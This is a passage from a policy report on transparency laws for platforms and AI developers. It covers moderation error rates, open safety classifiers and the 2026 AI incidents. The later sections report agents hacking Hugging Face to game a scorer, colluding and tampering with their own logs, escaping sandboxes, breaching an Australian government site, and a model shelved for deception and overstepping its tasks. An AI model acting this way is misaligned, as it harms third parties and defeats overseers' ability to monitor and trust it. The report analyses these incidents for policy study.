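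*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used a year of statements from five platforms and found that some content stayed online for weeks or months before removal. In a simulation of how illegal posts spread, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them, but removal after delays as long as those measured did not. The result depends on dates that the platforms supplied. The study also has no baseline from before the DSA, so it can't show whether the law made removal faster.

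### Error rates and moderation tools

None of the AI laws requires error rates for safety classifiers, but the DSA's harmonised reports give three measures for moderation software. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct, precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software flagged.

Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%, so by its own figures its software missed almost half of the violations. For users' content, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9%, precision of 86% and recall of only 0.15%, compared with recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

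**Illustration (assumed volume).** YouTube's three figures for users' content can all be true at once. Suppose the software checks a million items and 10,800 of them break the rules:

- Recall of 0.15% means that it catches 16 of the 10,800.
- Precision of 86% means that it also flags two or three harmless items by mistake.
- It misses 10,784 violations and judges everything else correctly, apart from those two or three items, so its accuracy is 98.9%.

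A program that flagged nothing would also be 98.9% accurate, so anyone who read only the accuracy figure would have seen no problem. YouTube's filter probably does better than that, since the company reported 30 million actions on users' content in the same six months. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way.

The largest platforms must break these figures down by the EU's 24 official languages, because software that works well in English may fail in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

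The DSA also requires platforms to give outsiders access to some software, including a searchable repository of advertisements and a form for reporting illegal content. These tools don't help other companies moderate their own services. The Commission has published the source code of the DSA Transparency Database, and researchers have released code for checking what platforms submit to it, so the DSA has led to some public tools for studying moderation.

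It is harder to tell whether the DSA has led any platform to share a moderation tool, because these studies examined filings and would not have detected such a release. The largest platforms seem to have little incentive to share tools, since they can reduce risks and improve their error rates with in-house software. Roblox, which has shared classifiers through ROOST, joins the DSA's strictest tier in January 2027. If it then began to share more and cited its new duties, that would be some evidence that the DSA encourages release.

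### Commission decisions on X and Meta

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, its advertising repository was unreliable and hard to search, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

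The Commission fined X two years after opening its investigation, and Chan wrote for the Associated Press that the fine risked renewing tension with Washington over free speech. None of the three breaches concerned statements of reasons, although researchers had been documenting implausible statements from X since 2023. A platform could conclude that filing poor statements carries little risk. The latest comparison of filings covers the months before the fine, so it cannot show whether X's statements improved afterwards.

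Meta's case is the clearest sign that DSA enforcement can change a product. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to make it easier to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that people no longer need to click up to 20 times to flag illegal content. Meta's duty was to provide a working tool, which officials could test by using it.

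Three days later the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that millions of these advertisements drew billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk assessments. The Commission also considers those assessments inadequate, partly because Meta did not properly examine scams that use AI-generated images of public figures.

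If the Commission confirms this finding, Meta will be a well-documented case of decoupling, having reported a danger every year without dealing with it. Meta can still reply. The maximum fine is 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for developers of general-purpose models.

### How the DSA applies to ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The company has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so there is no evidence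 yet of their effect.

Besides the yearly risk assessment and audit, OpenAI must now give approved researchers access to data and publish a repository of advertisements. These duties came soon after it announced that it would sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. Some of the reporting is not new, because OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its DSA transparency reports since 2024.

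It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because many conversations never involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it does not, they expect the assessment to examine how the model's training and choice of sources affect the information people receive.

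If they are right, the DSA may make more about ChatGPT's risks public than the AI Act does, because OpenAI must eventually publish an edited risk assessment under the DSA but can file its Model Report under the AI Act confidentially. Readers could then compare the risk assessment with OpenAI's system cards. The designation does not by itself bring ChatGPT into the database of statements of reasons, because online platforms must file there, but search engines need not.

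### Which lessons apply to AI developers

Researchers found many of the faults in platforms' filings by comparing two public sources. Outsiders cannot do this with the confidential reports developers send to the AI Office, so the office would have to find similar contradictions itself. The documents SB 53 requires are public, so outsiders can check them against each other, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's.

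The empty optional fields are a reason to doubt that the Code of Practice will lead signatories to publish their model documentation, since it only encourages them to consider doing so. Companies that leave a field blank in a form they already have to submit are unlikely to publish a whole document voluntarily.

Common templates would help readers of system cards, but experience under the DSA suggests they would not be enough. Platforms filled in the same form while disagreeing about what "automated" meant. Two developers could likewise report the share of dangerous requests their models refused after testing them on very different sets of requests. A useful template would have to define the test as well as the format of the result.

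Other lessons carry over less well because platforms moderate what other people post, while AI developers describe their own products. Platforms make millions of similar decisions, each affecting a user who can object, and researchers can find patterns in that many records even when individual ones are poor. A developer releases a few models a year, so outsiders have far fewer cases to compare, and the people a dangerous model might harm receive no notice. Article 86 of the AI Act, its closest equivalent to a statement of reasons, lets people affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played, but that explanation goes to the person who asked rather than into a public database.

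Vagueness is also more excusable in platforms' statements than in developers' system cards because of the difference in scale. A platform that files a million statements a day has to generate the text automatically, so some repetition is unavoidable. Developers write only a few system cards a year and can describe each model's tests and failures individually.

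## Whether the published tools and documents make AI safer

A published classifier reduces harm only if it labels content correctly, someone runs it in a product, and fewer harmful messages reach people as a result. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of open classifiers, but there is little evidence on who runs them and almost none on whether they have reduced harm. A system card or safety framework helps only if a regulator, a customer, a journalist or the company's staff act on it.

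### How accurate open classifiers are

OpenAI published results from three tests when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. The first is the internal test with several policies at once, which counts an item as correct only if every label is right. The second uses a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the third uses ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from messages people sent to an open-source chatbot.

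| Model | Internal test, all labels correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (in-house) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss, larger | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss, smaller | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Despite its low figures on the internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard may get most of its labels right. If a model labels each item under seven policies, gets 90% of individual labels right, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to one another, it would get all seven labels right on 0.9^7, or 48%, of items. OpenAI did not say how many policies it used.

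The extra training improved on the general gpt-oss models by 11 to 14 points on the internal test but by only about three to four points on the other two. A platform with one ordinary policy might therefore notice little difference between the classifier and the model it came from. The smaller version is nearly as accurate as the larger one, which helps platforms with little computing power.

OpenAI candidly warns about its classifier's cost and acknowledges that trained classifiers can outperform it. The report is less useful for judging how well the classifier works in different languages. It gives scores in 14 languages, from 60.2% in Yoruba to 85.3% in Spanish for the larger classifier at its highest reasoning setting. But these scores come from a general-knowledge exam, and OpenAI notes that they do not directly measure how well the model classifies content. The DSA's rule on reporting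 accuracy by language does not apply to a developer that gives a classifier away.

The classifiers also tended to do worse than the gpt-oss models at obeying a higher-priority instruction when a user's message contradicted it. OpenAI considers this less important because it does not recommend using the classifiers as chatbots. It may still matter, because classifiers read posts from the public, which can contain instructions.

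Open classifiers generally do worse in independent tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten of them, from companies including Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. But it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones, possibly because its training data included similar benchmark prompts. The drop for IBM's Granite Guardian was only 6.5 points. The new prompts were deliberate attacks, so the 33.8% score doesn't show how well Qwen3Guard handles ordinary messages. But the gap suggests that buyers should distrust rankings based only on public tests.

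Platforms that set a threshold for blocking also need a well-calibrated classifier, meaning one that is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine classifiers on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, especially under attack. A platform can correct for this by testing thresholds on its own content, but a small platform may not have enough labelled examples.

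Some of the best evidence that classifiers can work comes from a set that the developer did not release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude model. In an automated test, attacks designed to defeat Claude's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers required about 24% more computing and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. Although Anthropic ran the test itself, the result shows that a classifier can stop most known attacks on a particular product, which is a narrower task than applying any policy an outside user might write.

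### Whether anyone uses them

There is little public evidence of adoption. Download counts do not reliably measure it, because one download may be used to protect millions of users, while a thousand others may come from students or from automated tests that fetch the same file every night.

The clearest users of the published tools are other developers and researchers. As Alibaba's tests of Qwen3Guard showed, open classifiers give them a baseline for new classifiers, which probably helps to improve later ones. We cannot tell from this how many gaming forums or dating apps run an open classifier.

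Cost may limit adoption of the reasoning models in particular. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait, and steps in if the model finds something unsafe. A small platform could do the same, but people might see a harmful post before the software removed it. The simulation of takedown delays under the DSA suggests that a short delay is acceptable.

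The evaluations that came with these releases tested classifiers on fixed sets of examples rather than live traffic. They support the claim that a platform with no filter would catch more harmful content if it installed one, but they do not show that many such platforms have installed one. To find out whether a classifier reduces harm, a platform could run it on a randomly chosen half of its traffic for a month and compare how many harmful posts users saw and reported in each half.

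### The argument for disclosure

SB 53 is meant to solve what Ziosi and her co-authors call an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure gives them information for later laws, so on this view a law like SB 53 could succeed even if it changed no company's conduct in its first year.

Disclosure could also improve developers' conduct directly. Outsiders can compare a company's claims with other evidence, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework. A company that must publish the results of a risk assessment has to carry one out, and employees who find a problem can point out that the company must report on it. Customers can also compare suppliers, though this is difficult when each developer picks its own tests. Developers that sell mainly to businesses have higher transparency scores,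 which suggests that customers ask for this information.

Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She gives three examples.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers tests of whether the model could carry out dangerous tasks. The model sometimes refused, which left it unclear whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successful completions of the task, so it risked overstating the danger to avoid missing it. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but the card presents it as part of the method when it is a judgement about which mistake is worse.

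The same card reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway, relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More testing could measure the loss precisely without settling how much is acceptable.

Her third example is Anthropic's decision not to give pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. No rule seems to have required either decision.

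She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. The office would not prescribe the answers, but it could use the records to compare companies and identify outliers.

Her criticism is correct, but two of her examples also support the case for disclosure. She could identify OpenAI's choices because the company had described them in a published system card. But OpenAI decided which choices to describe, and a reader cannot object to one that the card omits.

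### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

The security incidents of 2026 are a harder test of disclosure, because reporting them would embarrass the companies. The most serious was the July attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

The law's reporting duty applies only to a "critical safety incident". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, such incidents include loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, if either causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. OpenAI's agents met part of the definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But nobody was hurt,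 and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but only outside an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI was running the kind of safety evaluation that the law excludes. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual filters to measure how well they could hack. The exclusion is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials with paperwork. But the drafters evidently did not provide for an evaluation that reached another company's servers.

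At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. State senator Scott Wiener thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, Pho reported in Mission Local. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the public might have learned nothing, because the report would have gone to the state in confidence.

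### How the attack became public

Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it claimed responsibility on 21 July.

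OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. OpenAI (2026) said that it wanted to help people who defend computer systems and to show what models could now do. But the company had little chance of keeping the matter secret, because Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack from its own records. OpenAI also said, accurately, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention that its alert came three days after the victim had gone public.

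The episode also shows what outside investigators can add. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some also tampered with records of their own actions. An engineer who believed the first explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers better. The later findings suggest that engineers need reliable records of what agents do.

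OpenAI controlled the scope of this inquiry. Mission Local reports that the investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, before either period began. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Outsiders were therefore much better able to explain why the agents attacked than why the company failed to notice.

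OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 would close a real gap, whatever its effect on competitors, by extending the law to models in training or under evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

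### Later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

Some disclosures came before any known outside pressure. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED wrote that week that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the most advanced models to have publicly disclosed a containment failure. No law required these disclosures, so company policy is the best explanation for them. KQED also pointed out that other developers' silence did not prove that their models had stayed contained.

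Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's admission, according to Constantin. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure led others to search their records, or made it safer for them to publish what they had already found.

Outside pressure is much easier to see in OpenAI's promise of disclosure rules. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define them, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's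 *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company released it with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

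The resulting framework is voluntary, but outsiders prompted it. OpenAI promised it one day after the wiki report, while California's attorney general was investigating the company over Hugging Face. The framework goes further than SB 53 by covering misbehaviour that injured nobody. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and it can change the framework without breaking any law.

Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is hard to credit Anthropic's policy alone for the disclosure and the change in practice, because by then the company had seen its main competitor suffer for staying silent.

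### The delay in telling Australia

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

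| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the Medicare site | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the responsible agency | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

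The agent reached program files, settings and some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, and no outsider seems to have known of it, so in that sense company policy brought it to light. But the company waited 29 days to tell the victim, and sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the manner of notification unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He announced the breach himself after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI sent the email five days after its admission about the German wiki, and that embarrassment may have prompted it to clear its backlog, though the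 correspondence described by Information Age doesn't prove this. The Australian government also took nine days to pass the message from the agency to the prime minister's office.

A legal deadline might have shortened the 29 days. If Australia had applied the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 17 August. The breach was far too minor to qualify under SB 53.

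No reporting deadline would have affected the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A company that monitors its models poorly will find fewer incidents to report. A law that punishes late reports without requiring monitoring could therefore reward companies for monitoring poorly, which is the best argument for the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed.

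### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety tests make the biggest difference when a bad result stops a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to an account relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

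OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model is good evidence against the view that its safety testing was purely for show. Decoupling theory predicts that commercial pressure would have led OpenAI to release the model, since withholding it meant giving up revenue. The stated reason was company policy, and no known law set the standard that the model failed. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow a safety framework, but OpenAI writes that framework itself.

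Outside pressure probably made the policy stricter. When the news broke, OpenAI was under investigation in California, and Australia's prime minister had just rebuked it. Even a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have been reckless to release a model with known problems of this kind.

The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. A developer doesn't have to publish one for a model it shelves, so the public gets test results for the models that passed, even though results from those that failed may reveal more about the dangers. In this case, the public learned of the failure through the press.

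### What has become clearer since February 2026

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it was too early to assess the new rules' effects. SB 53 had been in force for about a month, and the EU could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models.

That judgement about harm still holds ten months later. There is now better evidence on companies' conduct, and most of it is discouraging for the laws as written. SB 53's reporting duty did not apply to any of the incidents described above that have come before California officials, and companies have kept weakening commitments without clearly announcing it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

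But the incidents also show that counting legal filings would understate the value of disclosure. Hugging Face's announcement led to an admission from OpenAI. Admissions from two competitors, an outside investigation, tighter monitoring and a proposal to strengthen the law followed, almost all within six weeks. The laws may have contributed by making silence look riskier, but a few determined researchers and a victim with good records contributed more.

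SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, starting in 2027. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, the most likely explanation will be that the law defines incidents narrowly.

### Disclosure laws outside AI

Researchers have measured the effects of older disclosure laws. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breaches of health standards. Larger utilities must mail it to every household, while smaller ones may be allowed to publish it more cheaply. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The duty to mail the reports reduced violations at larger utilities by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

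Most households cannot switch to another water company, so competition does not explain the fall. Managers may have feared complaints or disliked signing a letter that admitted a violation. But part of the reported improvement may not have reflected cleaner water. The same researchers, with Katrina Jessoe, found in *Sampling Out* (2009) that some Massachusetts utilities took extra water samples, which lowered the share of bad results enough to avoid violating the rule on coliform bacteria. An AI developer could similarly repeat a test until the average looked acceptable.

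Restaurant hygiene grades were once the best-known success of mandatory disclosure. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in the window in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so illness later fell even in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Anyone who tries to measure the effect of an AI law by comparing incidents before and after 2026 will face the same problem, because an unusually bad period before the law could make almost any later year look like an improvement.

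The water reports had advantages that system cards lack. Regulators set the limit for each contaminant, every utility reported against the same limits, and the reports went directly to the people who drank the water. An AI developer usually chooses its own tests and thresholds and posts the results on its website, where few of the people at risk will read them.
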